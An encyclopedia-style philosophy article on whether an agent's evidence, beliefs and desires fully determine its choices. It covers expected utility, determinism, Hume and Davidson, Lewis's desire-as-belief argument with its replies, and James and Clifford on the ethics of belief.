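# Whether beliefs and evidence can fully determine what an agent does

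## What it would mean for beliefs and evidence to settle a choice

Whether an agent's beliefs and evidence determine what it does is a question in the philosophy of action. It overlaps with decision theory, which studies the reasoning behind choices, and with the much older debate about free will. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard assumption is that a person's beliefs and desires completely determine what she chooses on any given occasion, though not everyone accepts it. The disagreement involves several similar claims that are often confused, and a very small decision is enough to distinguish them.

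Ruth is about to go for a walk. The sky is grey, the forecast gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, and she takes an umbrella. A friend says she took it because of the forecast. He could mean that the evidence determined her belief, so that anybody who saw that sky and read that forecast would have thought rain about as likely as she did. He could mean that her belief determined her choice, so that once she thought rain that likely, she was bound to take the umbrella. He could mean that everything about her at that moment, including her mood, her habits, the state of her nerve cells and her opinion of the weather, left only one thing she could do. Or he could mean that someone who knew enough could have predicted at breakfast that she would take it.

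There are four links to distinguish: from evidence to belief, from belief to choice, from the agent's total state to its choice, and from a determined choice to a forecast of it. People easily confuse these links and often treat an argument for one as an argument for an adjacent one.

### From evidence to belief

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Ruth's credence in rain, for example, is 0.3. In simple cases, the evidence determines what a person's credence should be. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace (1902, English translation) imagined three urns, A, B and C. One holds only black balls and the other two only white. Someone is about to draw from C. A person who knows nothing more should give black a credence of one third. If she learns that A holds white balls, her credence should rise to one half, and if she then learns the same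 about B, she can be certain of black.

Evidence settles credences less clearly for weather than for draws from an urn. Laplace himself allowed that two people can reach different results from the same data, especially in complicated questions. One way this can happen is that they start with different credences. Under conditionalisation, the usual rule for learning, a person who becomes certain of a new fact should adopt the credences she previously held conditional on that fact, so her new credences depend on her old ones. Suppose two people see a dark cloud that is twice as likely to appear on a day that will turn wet as on a day that will stay dry. One began with a credence of 0.2 in rain and ends at about 0.33, while the other began at 0.1 and ends at about 0.18. Both have the same new evidence and have followed the rule. Some philosophers go further and hold that the evidence may not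 commit a rational person to any precise credence at all.

### From belief to choice

Now grant that the evidence has done its work, and that Ruth and her neighbour Karl both give rain a credence of exactly 0.3. What should they do? That depends on what they care about, and decision theorists represent this with utilities. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

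EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

Expected utility theory recommends the act for which this number is highest. The example is simpler with losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed, so the recommended act is the one with the lowest expected loss. A dry walk with free hands has a loss of 0. Carrying an umbrella has a loss of 1 for each of them. Getting wet has a loss of 5 for Ruth and 2 for Karl.

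| | Credence in rain | Cost of carrying | Cost of getting wet | Expected cost of going without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 |
| Karl | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 |

Ruth should carry the umbrella, since 1.5 is more than 1, and Karl should leave his at home, even though they agree completely about the weather. In general, Ruth should carry hers whenever her credence in rain is above 0.2 (1 divided by 5), and Karl should carry his only when his credence is above 0.5. Whenever they share a credence between those figures, they should act differently. What each should do therefore depends on their values as well as their beliefs.

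Knowing the order in which the two people rank the outcomes would not settle the choice either. Both prefer a dry walk with free hands to a dry walk with an umbrella, and both rank a soaking last, but they differ in how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows the same thing with different numbers. With a credence of 0.6 in rain, one set of utilities gives taking the umbrella an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. Another set, which ranks the outcomes in the same order, gives 4 and 4.4, so leaving the umbrella becomes the better choice.

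We can measure figures like 5 and 2 with a method that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, in 1944. We could offer Ruth a choice between carrying the umbrella for certain and a gamble that leaves her either soaked or dry with free hands, and vary the chance of a soaking until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at one in five, then getting wet is five times as bad for her as carrying the umbrella. The method cannot compare her with Karl, because her 5 is a multiple of her own 1. Both outcomes might barely bother her while Karl suffers badly from either, and the recommendations would stay the same.

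Followers of David Hume hold that the extra ingredient must be a desire, because belief never moves anyone without one. Anti-Humeans think that a belief about what would be good can move a person by itself, so Ruth and Karl might differ only in their beliefs about how bad it is to get soaked. On either view, a belief about rain is not enough to settle the choice. David Lewis argued in 1988 and 1996 that expected utility theory rules out the anti-Humean view, because an agent whose desires had to match her beliefs about goodness would become incoherent as she learned new things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, several philosophers have replied that some versions of the view escape the argument, or that Lewis's proof rests on a false assumption.

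The claim worth arguing over is therefore the wider one that an agent's evidence, beliefs and desires together fix what it chooses, referred to here as determination by reasons. Expected utility theory does not establish this claim. Philosophers mostly use the theory to work out what people should do, and in many real situations it wrongly predicts what they actually do. Ruth can calculate correctly, judge that she ought to take the umbrella, and still leave without it, an instance of what philosophers call weakness of will. An agent's reasons can also fix every choice even if those choices break the theory's rules. Someone who always guards against the worst outcome, however improbable, does not maximise expected utility, yet her choices may follow strictly from what she believes and wants.

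Whether beliefs and evidence can settle a choice also depends on what a desire is. Some economists treat preferences as simply choices, or dispositions to choose. On that view, "she chose what she preferred" cannot be false and explains nothing. Most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgement that underlies the choice and explains it. The claim that reasons determine choice is substantive only if such judgements exist apart from the choosing.

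### From the agent's total state to its choice

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Laplace gave the most famous illustration, an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything at a single instant, and can carry out any calculation on these data. He wrote that for such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and that it would know the future as well as the past. Later writers call this intelligence Laplace's demon.

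The definition mentions the whole world because what happens in one part of it can depend on influences from outside that part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Mary, who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star, Sirius, has caught her eye. A month earlier, that light had not yet reached the solar system, so the state of the solar system at that time did not fix what she would do. Predicting it would have required the state of everything within a light-month of her. Likewise, an agent's total state at a given time fixes its later choice only together with whatever reaches it from outside before it chooses.

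Another example from the same entry shows how much determinism differs from determination by reasons. Ted is watching football on a Saturday afternoon, feels thirsty, remembers how pleasant a beer was on other Saturdays, and goes to the fridge. His thirst and his memory seem to be his reasons for going, but they are sufficient for his going only if the phone does not ring with terrible news and no asteroid is heading for his house. The list of exceptions is endless, and it might even have to include Ted's simply deciding not to go. The state of the world in 1900, together with deterministic laws, would need no such list, because it would entail whether the phone rings, along with everything else.

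So determinism can be true while determination by reasons is false. Take two mornings on which Ruth has the same evidence, the same credence of 0.3 and the same dislike of getting wet. On Monday she takes the umbrella. On Tuesday she has slept badly, feels a flash of irritation at the thing, and leaves it in the stand. Every event in her brain on both days may have followed from earlier events by exact laws. The complete state of the world differed between the mornings, as determinism requires if her acts differed. Her evidence, beliefs and desires did not differ, and determination by reasons requires that they should have. (A defender may answer that the irritation was itself a passing desire. That reply needs a limit: if every cause of an act counts as a desire, the thesis becomes true by definition.)

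Laplace argued that because nothing can occur without a cause, even "the freest will" cannot act without a motive that determines it, including when the options seem indifferent. If the will acted in one situation and not in another exactly like it, he reasoned, its choice would be an effect without a cause. At most, this argument shows that something must differ between the two situations, but that difference could be bad sleep rather than a motive.

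Reasons can also determine a choice without determinism. Suppose that Ruth consults a faulty weather gadget in which the decay of a radium atom determines whether the rain warning lights up, and that nothing beforehand fixes when the atom decays. Determinism is then false. But if the light fixes her belief, and that belief and her desires together fix her choice, then her reasons completely determine what she chooses.

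### Chance, ignorance and forecasts

The decay of a radium atom and the toss of a coin both seem to be matters of chance, but perhaps in different senses. The uncertainty about the coin may be only ignorance. When experimenters control the starting conditions precisely enough and shut out interference, the coin lands the same way each time. Laplace thought that all chance was of this sort, and that the path of a single molecule of air is as certain as a planet's orbit, differing only in that we do not know it. Chance is irreducible when nothing in the prior state of the world fixes the outcome. On the common understanding of quantum mechanics, even the fullest possible description of a radium atom leaves open when it will decay.

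Whether the world contains any irreducible chance is unsettled. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm constructed a deterministic theory that matches the predictions of standard non-relativistic quantum mechanics, although nobody has yet extended it into a full alternative to the quantum field theories of modern particle physics. Observing erratic behaviour will not easily settle the question either, because deterministic systems can look random. A ball on an idealised billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle obeys deterministic laws, but each bounce off the obstacle magnifies even tiny differences in its starting direction, and a coarse record of its positions looks random. Ruth's credence of 0.3 does not bear on the question, because she could hold it whether or not the rain was already certain to fall.

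Even if a choice is determined, people may not be able to predict it. Laplace linked determinism to predictability by imagining an intelligence with complete knowledge and unlimited powers of calculation, and no forecaster inside the world has either. Prediction can also succeed where determinism fails. Nobody may be able to foretell when one atom will decay, yet physicists predict very accurately how long half of a large sample will take to decay. Karl may be able to guess quite well whether Ruth will take her umbrella, though he knows no neuroscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism concludes that determinism and predictability have no logical connection at all for human beings and other finite predictors. Whether anything could always predict a determined choice is a further question.

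Determinism also differs from fatalism, the idea that certain events will happen whatever anyone does. If determinism is true, Ruth's thinking about the rain is one of the events by which the past leads her to carry the umbrella. A fatalist would say that she was going to carry it whatever she thought.

### Free choice, and the views in dispute

Determinism worries people mainly because it seems to rule out freedom. If the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, then it seems that nobody could ever have acted differently, and that the real source of every act lies in events long before the agent was born.

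Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist even if determinism is true. Some compatibilists argue that people can do otherwise even under determinism, while others argue that free choice does not require this ability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compatibilism*, 2004).

Libertarianism, which in this debate is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the view that free choice exists and requires determinism to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* (2000) describes the conception of freedom behind this view as one in which "a plurality of alternatives is open" to the agent, who determines which one she pursues.

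Neither position implies that an agent's reasons fix its choices, or that they don't. A compatibilist can believe that Ruth's reasons always determine what she does, or that her moods often do. The five views below disagree mainly about the links from belief to choice and from total state to choice.

People who think beliefs and desires together settle every choice accept the link from belief to choice, provided desires are added. Those who think impulse and temperament overrule the evidence reject that link, but they can accept the link from total state to choice, because temperament may have causes too. Those who think some choices are matters of chance reject the link from total state to choice. They hold that Ruth might have left the umbrella behind even if everything about her and her surroundings had been exactly the same. Libertarians who think the will adds something of its own also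 reject this link, but they attribute the difference to Ruth herself rather than to luck. Those who think choice is real at the level of the agent allow that the complete physical state of the world may fix what Ruth's body does, but they deny that Ruth, described as a person with beliefs and options, therefore had only one course open to her.

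## The view that beliefs and desires together settle every choice

Ruth takes an umbrella and Karl leaves his at home, although they agree about the chance of rain. Ruth minds getting wet more than Karl does, and that is enough to explain the difference. People who hold that beliefs and desires settle every choice think that all choices work this way. On this view, a person's motives may pull her in different directions, like ropes on a boat, and their combined pull determines what she does. She needs no separate act of will to decide between them.

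### Motives from Socrates to Hume

The oldest version of the view explains choice almost entirely by belief. In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly does the worse of two things. Most people think that someone can know what is best and still be led away from it by anger, fear or pleasure. Socrates replies that if pleasure is what makes things good, a person "overcome by pleasure" would be choosing a smaller good over a larger one because the smaller one was good, which is absurd. He thinks the person has misjudged the size of the pleasures. A pleasure close at hand looks bigger than a distant one, as a nearby figure looks taller, and a person skilled in measuring would correct for the distance. On this view, a man who drinks tonight and regrets it tomorrow has not acted against his knowledge, because he lacked that knowledge when he picked up the glass.

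This argument assumes that people do what they most want and that they most want what they judge best. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980), a paper on weakness of will, rejects the second assumption and suggests that Plato accepted it because he thought everyone was mainly self-interested. J. David Velleman questions even the milder idea that people act intentionally only when they see something desirable in the act or its results. He calls the agent who fits this idea "a square" and doubts that anything as general as agency could require such a narrow outlook. Someone who smashes a plate in despair may see no good in it, but he wants to smash it and believes that throwing it at the wall will do so. Beliefs and desires could therefore settle every choice even if people often want what they think is bad.

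Thomas Hobbes explained choice mainly by desire rather than belief. When a man considers whether to do something, Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651), appetites, aversions, hopes and fears arise in him by turns as he thinks of the good and bad consequences. Hobbes called this whole alternation deliberation, and he called the last appetite or aversion before the act the will. Nothing else chooses among the appetites. Hobbes concluded that animals have wills too, since their appetites also alternate, and that a man who throws his goods into the sea to stop his ship from sinking does it willingly. But if "the will" means whichever appetite came last, nobody could fail to act on it. We can use the claim to predict what someone will do only if we can tell how strong the appetites are before we see the act.

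Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that a prevailing reason always prompts the will, but that reasons "incline without necessitating". He called a thing necessary when its opposite involves a contradiction, as a four-sided triangle does. Ruth's leaving the umbrella involves no contradiction, so her taking it is not necessary in this sense, but on Leibniz's view it is certain, given her reasons, that she will take it. In his letters to Samuel Clarke, a defender of Isaac Newton, Leibniz compared motives to the weights on a balance, except that motives do not act from outside, because they are the mind's own dispositions to act. He included among them perceptions too faint for the person to notice, which he thought could tip the choice even between options that seem equal. If he was right, what settles a choice may include much that the person could not report as a reason.

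David Hume separated beliefs from desires in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason discovers what is true and what causes what, but that these discoveries move only people who care about the result. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to know whether he can pay his debts. On this view, beliefs still have a great deal of influence. If I long for a piece of fruit because I think it delicious, and you convince me that it tastes foul, my longing stops. But my new belief changes what I want only because I already cared about the taste.

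Hume concluded that reason is the slave of the passions. Lewis, in *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999), points out that some of Hume's passions are calm and suggests calling them all "desires". He then restates the doctrine in terms of decision theory, as the claim that people's actions serve their values according to their credences.

### Why an act without a motive would not be one's own

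People who hold this view think that a person settles a choice through her motives, whereas opponents often feel that if her motives settle it, she does not. Suppose Ruth believes that rain is likely, wants to stay dry and does not mind carrying things. If she left her umbrella behind although nothing she wanted or believed counted in favour of leaving it, she would probably be as puzzled as by a twitch in her arm, and she could not tell a friend why she did it.

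Hume argued that acts are over quickly and reflect neither credit nor discredit on a person unless they come from something lasting in his character. When we call someone generous for giving money away, we assume he gave it because he wanted to help. If the gift had no connection with anything he wanted, it would be lucky for the recipient, but we could learn nothing about the giver from it. On this view, a person whose acts were independent of his motives would lose control over them.

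The argument works best against acts that have no motive at all. A critic can reply that Ruth has one motive for taking the umbrella and another for leaving it, so she acts for a reason whichever she does. Her act would then be hers even if her motives together did not determine which of them she acted on. Defenders answer that her wish to have her hands free explains why leaving the umbrella appealed to her, but it cannot explain why she left it rather than took it, because she had the same wish in the case where she took it.

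### Reasons as causes

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers accepted that people act for reasons but denied that reasons cause actions. On their account, giving a reason makes an act intelligible by showing how it fits with what the person wanted and thought. Donald Davidson argued against them in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). In his sense, a reason combines a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind with a belief that one's act is of that kind.

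Suppose Karl visits his rich uncle. He wants to cheer the old man up, and he would also like to inherit the house. Each desire, together with the belief that a visit would serve it, makes the visit reasonable. Yet he may have gone only to cheer his uncle up. Both reasons fit the act equally well, so fit alone cannot distinguish the reason he acted on from the one he merely had. Davidson thought the best account of the difference was that one reason caused the visit and the other did not.

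Davidson's opponents had objected that a desire to visit and a visit are too closely connected in meaning to be cause and effect. He replied that the connection lies in how we describe the events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, yet something did cause the fire. Others objected that causes require laws, and that nobody knows a strict law linking reasons to acts. He answered with the example of a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper, that causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another paper on Wednesday. Nobody expects a law that links events by the pages they are reported on, but there may be a law that covers these two events under a different description. The same may be true of Karl's desire and his visit.

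This is probably the most influential argument that motives cause acts, but it does not show that reasons determine them. A reason can cause an act that it would not have caused if the person had been in another mood, just as a spark can cause a fire that it would not have started in damp hay. Davidson himself thought that people sometimes act against their own judgement of what is best. He later argued that strict laws would describe people in physical terms, without mentioning beliefs or desires. If he is right, Karl's complete physical state might determine his visit even though his beliefs and desires, described as such, do not.

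To get from Davidson's conclusion to the stronger one, a defender needs to add that other things affect an intentional act only by changing what the person believes or wants. On this view, tiredness makes Ruth leave the umbrella only by making her want to carry less. This is plausible in many cases, but it is a psychological claim that could turn out to be false.

### Whether belief alone could be enough

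If desires were a kind of belief, or followed from beliefs, a person's beliefs alone could settle her choices. Anti-Humeans think that judging an act good can motivate a person in this way.

The anti-Humean case has some intuitive force. In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), Lewis considers a department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend of yours, sensible and pleasant to work with. Meane is the reverse, but he is a slightly better philosopher. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that appointing him would be good. The anti-Humean says that your belief has overridden your desires. Lewis replies that you also want to hire the best candidate. He calls that desire cold, because you take no pleasure in the thought of fulfilling it, and calls your desire to have Neiss as a colleague warm. Humeans never claimed that only warm desires move people.

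The reply is consistent, but it relies on a very broad use of "desire". If any state that moves someone counts as a desire, the anti-Humean can agree that desire always moves us and still ask whether some of these desires are beliefs about what is good. Lewis tried to show that the answer to this question, at least in its simplest form, must be no.

Write C(A) for a person's credence in a proposition A, and V(A) for how much she values its being true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis writes Å, pronounced "A halo", for the proposition that it would be good if A were true. To keep things simple, he starts by treating everything as either good or not good. The thesis he attacks, Desire as Belief, is that for every rational person and every proposition,

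V(A) = C(Å)

Suppose Ruth's sister Anna may soon move to Ruth's town. If Ruth is half sure that the move would be good, the thesis requires her to desire it to degree 0.5. Her degree of desire must still match her degree of belief that the move would be good as she learns new things, and Lewis argues that this requirement creates a problem for the thesis.

He first argues that learning A does not change V(A). The value of Anna's moving is an average over the ways the move might go, each weighted by its probability given that she moves. She might find work she loves, or she might hate the place. When Ruth learns that Anna is definitely moving, these conditional probabilities stay the same, and so does the average.

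Ruth's credence that the move is good may well change, however. By conditionalisation, it becomes the credence she previously gave to its being good on the condition that Anna moves, written C(Å|A). Since the equation must hold both before and after the news,

C(Å) = V(A) = V(A) after learning A = C(Å|A)

The two ends of this line together imply that A and Å must be probabilistically independent, so learning that Anna is moving must never make Ruth more or less confident that the move is good.

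It is hard to believe that, as Piller puts it in *Doing What Is Best*, nothing could ever be evidence for its own goodness. He imagines that John goes to parties only when he is in a good mood, and that when he is, the party succeeds. John's arrival is then evidence that it is good he came.

An anti-Humean might insist that a rational person's credences in A and in Å, the proposition that A is good, are always independent. Lewis's last step shows that they could not stay independent. Suppose Ruth's credences in A and Å are both 0.5 and independent, so that each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. She then learns that at least one of the two propositions is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false, and conditionalisation spreads its probability evenly over the other three.

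| | Before | After learning "A or A is good" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna moves, and it is good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Anna moves, and it is not good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Anna stays away, and a move would have been good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Anna stays away, and a move would not have been good | 0.25 | 0 |

Ruth's credence that the move is good has risen from 0.5 to 0.67, the total of the first and third rows. But given that Anna moves, only the first two rows matter, and they are still equally likely, so C(Å|A) remains 0.5 and Å is no longer independent of A. Ruth's desire should not have changed, because what she learned did not rule out any way Anna might move or alter the relative probabilities of those ways. V(A) therefore stays at 0.5, while the thesis requires it to be 0.67. Ruth has to give up either the equation or the ordinary rule for learning, and Lewis thought it plainly better to give up the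 equation.

### Replies to Lewis

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, changed the equation. His example concerns Aunt Agatha, whose sole heir cares only about money. The heir would consider her death good if she died rich, which will happen only if there is no recession. She would hate to die in a falling market, so she is more likely to survive a recession than a boom. If, for illustration, recession and boom are equally likely, and Agatha has a 20 per cent chance of dying in a recession and a 40 per cent chance in a boom, then the heir's credence that her death would be good is 0.5, the chance of a boom. But if she dies, the probability of a boom rises to 0.67. It seems he should use the 0.67 in working out how much to hope for her death.

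Price's general principle, which Piller quotes, is that we should assess a possible outcome on the hypothesis that it is the actual one. This gives

V(A) = C(Å|A)

For Ruth, both sides of the new equation are 0.5 before and after she learns the disjunction. The proof does not apply, because independence no longer follows.

Piller thinks this has the odd result that someone convinced that whatever happens is good must give a value of 1 to both A and its negation. That may be less damaging than he supposes. If V measures how welcome a piece of news would be, a perfect optimist should welcome the news of A and the news of its negation equally.

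Lewis replied that Price concedes too much with the new equation. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs this reply by distinguishing two kinds of anti-Humean. Weak anti-Humeans think that a rational person's beliefs fix her desires, but allow that two rational people with the same starting credences and the same evidence may want different things. Strong anti-Humeans agree that beliefs fix desires, but think that two such people must want the same things. According to Lewis, Price's equation means that people value A to the extent that they expect something objectively good to happen if A is true, with the same standard of goodness for everyone. This is strong anti-Humeanism. Lewis found it consistent and did not try to refute it, but it was not the view he had been arguing about.

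The distinction matters for whether evidence can determine action. If the strong view were true, two rational town planners who began with the same credences and read the same reports could not differ over whether a quiet village matters more than new houses. Their evidence and starting credences would together fix their desires and, if beliefs and desires settle choices, their choices too. Lewis's proof gives no reason to reject this possibility. Most people doubt it because reasonable, well-informed people seem to want different things.

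Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, keep the original equation but let the meaning of "good" change. The proof assumes that Å is the same proposition for every person and at every stage of their learning. But suppose that "A is good" means something like "I approve of A". Then the proposition it expresses depends on the speaker's state of mind, and may change when Ruth's does. Her credence in the old proposition has gone up to 0.67, but that proposition may no longer be what she would mean by calling the move good.

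Lewis foresaw this and thought it too easy. If we may choose a new proposition for each state of mind, we can nearly always find one whose credence matches the desire, but we have no grounds for calling it the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit reply that familiar moral theories already supply a proposition that shifts with the agent's state of mind, so we don't have to pick one just to match the desire. Many philosophers think that the right act for someone is the one she expects to do the most good. Which act is right for her then depends on her credences and can change when she learns something, even if what counts as good never changes.

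Another problem is that if one person says "it is good" and another says "it is not good", both may be truthfully reporting their own attitudes, and so may not be contradicting each other. Hájek and Pettit think such people can still have something to argue about. If they assume that their minds work alike, a difference in attitude suggests that one of them has missed some information or made a mistake.

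Other critics reject a premise of the proof. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, deny that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which V(A) is usually taken to measure how welcome the news of A would be. If you already know that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is no news, so its value drops to neutral. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, doubts that every proposition can be learned on its own. Ruth would need to learn exactly "Anna is moving or it would be good if she did" without changing her other views about what is good, and it is not clear what experience could teach her that. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest measuring desire by what an act would bring about instead of by what it is evidence for, but Williams argues that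 most ways of making this precise still allow a version of the proof.

Even if the proof fails, the simple equation is probably false. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann were saved, and you want both of them saved about twice as much as you want her alone saved. The equation would then require your credence that saving both would be good to be about twice a number already close to 1, but credences cannot exceed 1. Goodness therefore has to come in degrees. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness. This thesis is consistent with decision theory, and Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept it, though they would still disagree about whether goodness depends on what people want.

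Piller gives a more general reason to think that Lewis's argument cannot rule out every necessary link between belief and desire. The proof does not depend on a lofty sense of "good". If we read Å as "A is best by the standards of my own desires", the same steps would show that a Humean who reflects correctly on her own desires cannot reliably want what she believes to be best by those standards. But any theory of rational choice needs to allow for someone who can. Lewis's argument therefore establishes at most that desire does not match belief in goodness in one especially simple way, and it remains open whether beliefs could be enough to determine what an agent does.

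### When reasons cause an act in the wrong way

Davidson himself raised a problem for the claim that motives determine an act in "Freedom to Act" (1973), and it arises whether motives consist of beliefs and desires or of beliefs alone. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands shake and the rope slips through them. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and also caused him to let go, but he did not drop the man intentionally and may not even have decided anything.

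Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also come after the person has acted. In another case Davidson discusses, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise starts a stampede of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fired on purpose and got the result he wanted, but because of how the victim died, this was hardly an ordinary intentional killing.

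Davidson concluded that reasons must cause an act in the right way, but he despaired of spelling out what the right way is. One suggestion is that the act must be sensitive to what the reasons are about. A climber who meant to drop his companion would have pulled a lever if he had believed he needed to, whereas shaking hands do not adjust to such beliefs. But this condition may not be enough. A surgeon could read a paralysed man's intentions from his brain and move the man's arm to match them every time. The movements would be perfectly sensitive to the man's reasons, but philosophers disagree about whether they would be his actions.

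Determination by reasons is a thesis about choices, and the climber made none, but the same problem can arise when someone does choose. Karl wants a promotion and believes that a bold investment would win it for him. The prospect makes him so agitated that he can no longer think about his career, and in that state he picks the bold investment because he likes its name. His ambition and his belief led to this choice, and given the rest of his circumstances they may even have guaranteed it, but he did not choose the investment in order to get the promotion.

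A choice is therefore "determined by reasons" only if the person's beliefs and desires lead to it because of their content, and through the person treating them as reasons. It is not enough that those beliefs and desires are always followed by that choice. An observer who could predict every one of Karl's choices from his beliefs and desires would still need to find out how they led to his choices before concluding that he had chosen for those reasons.

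## The view that impulse and temperament overrule the evidence

Karl wanted a promotion, became agitated, and picked an investment because he liked its name. Some people think much of human conduct is like this. On their view, impulse and temperament can affect what people conclude from the evidence, so that two people read the same forecast and form different opinions about the rain. They can also keep a person from acting on her judgement, so that she decides an umbrella would be best and walks out without one.

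### Where the evidence runs out

The American philosopher and psychologist William James, in *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897), argued that feelings often shape belief and sometimes should. He began the title essay by conceding that nobody can make himself believe, just by wanting to, that Abraham Lincoln never existed or that the two one-dollar bills in his pocket add up to a hundred dollars. But James thought that educated people hold many of their opinions for reasons other than evidence. He told his audience that they all believed in molecules, democracy and necessary progress mostly because those opinions had prestige. He counted fear, hope, prejudice, imitation and the pressure of one's social set among the influences that make an idea believable.

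These influences can also affect which evidence a person looks at. A leading biologist once told James that even if telepathy were real, scientists ought to band together to suppress it, because it would undo the uniformity of nature. Someone with that attitude is unlikely to examine the evidence for telepathy carefully.

James defended the influence of feeling only for what he called a genuine option, a choice between two hypotheses that meets three conditions. It must be living, so that both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities. It must be momentous, like an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole, which may never come again. And it must be forced, so that the person cannot avoid choosing. His example of an option that is not forced is going out with or without an umbrella, since Ruth could always stay at home. "Either accept this truth or go without it" is forced,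 because anyone who declines to answer is going without it.

James held that when an option is genuine and the evidence cannot decide it, our "passional nature" not only may but must decide. He argued that leaving the question open is also a decision and carries the same risk of missing the truth. A man who puts off proposing to a woman until he is sure she will be a perfect wife loses her as certainly as if he had married someone else. James thought religious belief presented many people with the same kind of choice. Most scientific questions do not force a choice, and for those he recommended waiting for the evidence.

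So in this essay passion decides only what clear evidence leaves open. James gave temperament a similar role in "The Sentiment of Rationality", an earlier essay that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William James* describes. He argued that when two accounts of the world satisfy logic equally well, people choose the one that suits their emotional make-up. Some become idealists because they want a universe they can feel at home in, while others find idealism stifling and prefer a materialist universe with no special place for them. James believed in real chance and in the power of effort, but this argument needs neither, because a person's temperament may itself have causes.

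### Clifford's shipowner

James was answering the mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford, who had argued in 1877 that nobody is ever entitled to believe anything "upon insufficient evidence". According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2022), Clifford seems to have counted as evidence any experience or reasoning that helps show whether a belief is true.

Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts whether she is seaworthy, and repairs would be expensive. He reminds himself that she has come home safely from many voyages, trusts in Providence, and gradually talks himself into a sincere belief that she is safe. She sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford thought him guilty of the deaths, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had.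 He also thought that careless believers make those around them careless, so no belief is entirely private.

In his story, Clifford assumes that a man's interests can give him a belief his evidence does not support. He and James therefore agreed that passion can influence belief, but disagreed about whether it ever should. Even that disagreement may have been smaller than their language suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* points out that Clifford took a more moderate position later in his essay, when he explained what makes evidence sufficient. James would not have excused the shipowner, who could have had the ship inspected.

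James and Clifford disagreed mainly about how to weigh two aims, believing truths and avoiding errors. James observed that these can conflict, since the surest way to avoid error is to believe nothing. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle for ever rather than risk a single wound. He argued that Clifford's caution also expresses a passion, the fear of being duped.

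We can put this in numbers. Score a true belief as 1, suspending judgement as 0, and a false belief as −w, where w measures how much a person minds being wrong. If her credence is p, the expected score of believing is

p − (1 − p) × w

which is above zero whenever p is greater than w / (1 + w). Suppose Ruth and Karl both have a credence of 0.8 that a painting is genuine. Karl minds an error twice as much as he values a truth, so his threshold is 0.67 and he believes it. Ruth minds an error nine times as much, so her threshold is 0.9 and she suspends judgement. They have read the evidence in the same way, and temperament accounts for the difference.

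It is less clear that this difference would affect what they do. If choices depend on credences and utilities, two people with a credence of 0.8 and the same tastes would pay the same price for the painting, whatever either of them "believes". James would have found a belief that doesn't affect action odd, since he measured belief by a person's willingness to act on it. Temperament would have to change how likely the person thinks something is in order to change a choice through belief.

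### Whether evidence permits more than one belief

Modern philosophers disagree about whether temperament could affect what a person believes without making the person irrational. According to the uniqueness thesis, a given body of evidence permits at most one rational attitude to any proposition. Permissivists deny this. Suppose two people see the same dark cloud but end with different credences in rain because they started with different ones. Permissivists can say that both are rational, while a defender of uniqueness has to say that at least one of them should have started with a different credence.

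Roger White defended uniqueness in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005) with a thought experiment about a pill. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could reach one of these beliefs by studying the evidence for a week, or she could swallow a pill that gives her one of them at random. If both beliefs are rational on the evidence, it is hard to see why studying it gives her a better chance of being right than the pill does. It seems absurd that studying the evidence would be no better than taking the pill, so White concluded that the evidence cannot permit both beliefs.

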